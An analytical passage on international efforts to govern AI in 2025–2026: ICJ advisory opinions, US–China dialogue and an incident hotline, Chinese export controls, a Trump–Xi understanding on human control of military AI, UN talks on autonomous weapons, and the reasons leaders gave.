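*How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) argues that warnings from technology companies' leaders call for urgent international legal efforts. Existing law already includes relevant duties. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. In 2025 it advised that states have a duty to prevent significant harm to the climate. Countries without advanced AI could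 ask the UN General Assembly to request a similar opinion on AI, and neither the United States nor China could veto the request.

That would give Kenya or Brazil a way to object to risks that foreign laboratories take with their citizens' lives. But an advisory opinion is not binding, and the court has no inspectors. Neither the United States nor China accepts its general authority to hear cases against them. A favourable opinion might still strengthen a norm, as the largely symbolic gas declaration of 1899 did.

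### From Paris to Washington

None of these proposals is close to becoming law. In February 2025 about 60 countries, including China, signed a general declaration on AI at a summit in Paris, but the United States and Britain refused. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a yearly dialogue between governments and a panel of 40 scientists to assess AI, neither of which can make rules. The next month Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all attempts to put AI under central international control.

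When Trump visited President Xi in Beijing in May 2026, the two governments discussed AI only lightly, and neither mentioned their technology rivalry in its account of the meeting, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. In July the leaders of Cambodia, Kazakhstan and Thailand joined scientists and officials at a large AI conference in Shanghai. *Who Gets to Write the Rules on AI?* (2026) presents China as taking on a role the United States once held in efforts to control nuclear and chemical weapons. A 2026 Brookings briefing is titled *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

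AI became a more urgent subject in September, after the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused the industry of "gambling with our lives". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Tesla then called for stricter regulation. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said such regulation would require cooperation with China, though he also wanted to stop China from becoming the dominant AI power. Trump called fears of extinction a "sick conspiracy" to help China win. Chinese officials and state media accused Amodei of "fearmongering" to help the United States.

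Within weeks the two governments were more conciliatory. During Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round by November. They also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which some compared to the Cold War hotline. The two official texts nearly match, but the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the governments also promised to speed up work on communications for military crises.

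Berkowitz points out that nobody has explained which incidents would be serious enough to report through the AI channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. The two governments could use the channel to share the warning signs that Wagman wants them to agree on, but only if they first decide what those signs are. China does not regard the arrangement as a substitute for wider rules. In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesman said the UN should be the main channel for governing AI.

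### Export controls, Shenzhen and Geneva

In October China proposed to control exports of 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would apply to sending restricted models abroad, but not to foreigners using them through a website. It would also exempt technology already public. The Chinese government said one aim was to prevent misuse. The controls could slow the spread of dangerous models, but China drafted them alone and could equally use them to put pressure on other countries.

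On 11 November Bessent said he hoped to use the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen to build the warning channel and exchange standards for testing models, as the Chinese news site Phoenix reported in *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). On 16 November the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two sides left their disputes over chips and export controls unresolved.

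Bessent named the agreement on human involvement in military decisions as a major achievement of the trip, but he described it in two ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". Under the second version, an army might let a drone choose and kill a single soldier without human involvement. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention the agreement. In it, Xi says more generally that the two countries should coordinate on safety risks and always keep AI under human control.

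Even a precise version of the promise would be very hard to check. A drone that waits for an operator's approval and one that does not may differ only in their software, which the owner could change after an inspector had left. The two leaders also give up little by making the promise, because each wants to command his own forces. The promise extends a November 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

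Two days after the Shenzhen meeting, governments at a UN conference in Geneva decided to begin developing rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of talks. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to write a text. The United States had wanted to spend five years on a non-binding agreement, and Russia also opposes binding rules.

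The steps taken since September differ in their legal force and in who could check them:

| Step | Legal force | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Political promise | Each government can see whether the other attends and replies |
| China's export controls | Draft; Chinese law once final | Chinese officials, through licences |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Political understanding, announced by the US Treasury secretary | Nobody, on the terms he described |
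| Rules on autonomous weapons | None yet; states have not decided whether the rules will bind them | There is nothing to check yet |

None of these steps limits how powerful an AI system anyone may build. They are closer to the direct line that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis than to the test ban the two governments signed the same year. Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who think the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers could destroy each other and saw a common interest in stopping others from getting the bomb. They doubt that a broad agreement on AI is likely until the major powers share an idea of what a stable balance would look like. In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed to draw up a plan for "strategic stability" between their countries, but Xinhua's account does not say what this would mean for AI. They are due to meet again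 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### The reasons leaders gave

In these statements, neither Trump nor Xi said that governing AI requires giving up human exceptionalism. Xi wants AI to stay under human control, and his vice-president, Han Zheng, called for a "people-centered approach" at the UN in September. Both phrases put humans first, so they fit the case for human dignity better than they fit Li and Wu's proposal to treat AI as an equal. But neither Xi nor Han argued from the special worth of human beings, and a government can want AI under human control simply because it wants to stay in control itself.

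The objections were about helping rivals. Trump said that fear of AI would help China, and Chinese officials said it would help the United States. Trump did not argue that machines could never outthink people, and his government calls the technology "super intelligence", although he chose the name because he disliked the word "artificial". His dismissal of fears of extinction could equally reflect a belief that the human species is safe or a wish to win the race, and we cannot tell which from his public remarks. Tannenwald could study what American officials thought of nuclear weapons because she had records of their private discussions, but no comparable records of these meetings are public.

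Pope Leo XIV, a head of state as well as a religious leader, is the clearest exception. In October he based his argument for international institutions to govern AI on a belief in the unique dignity of human beings. The draft treaty published with Yudkowsky and Soares's book starts instead from alarm at the prospect of "the deaths of all people". It asks governments to stop assuming that the species is safe, and it justifies denying chips to non-members as a way to protect "all life on Earth" as well as the treaty's members.
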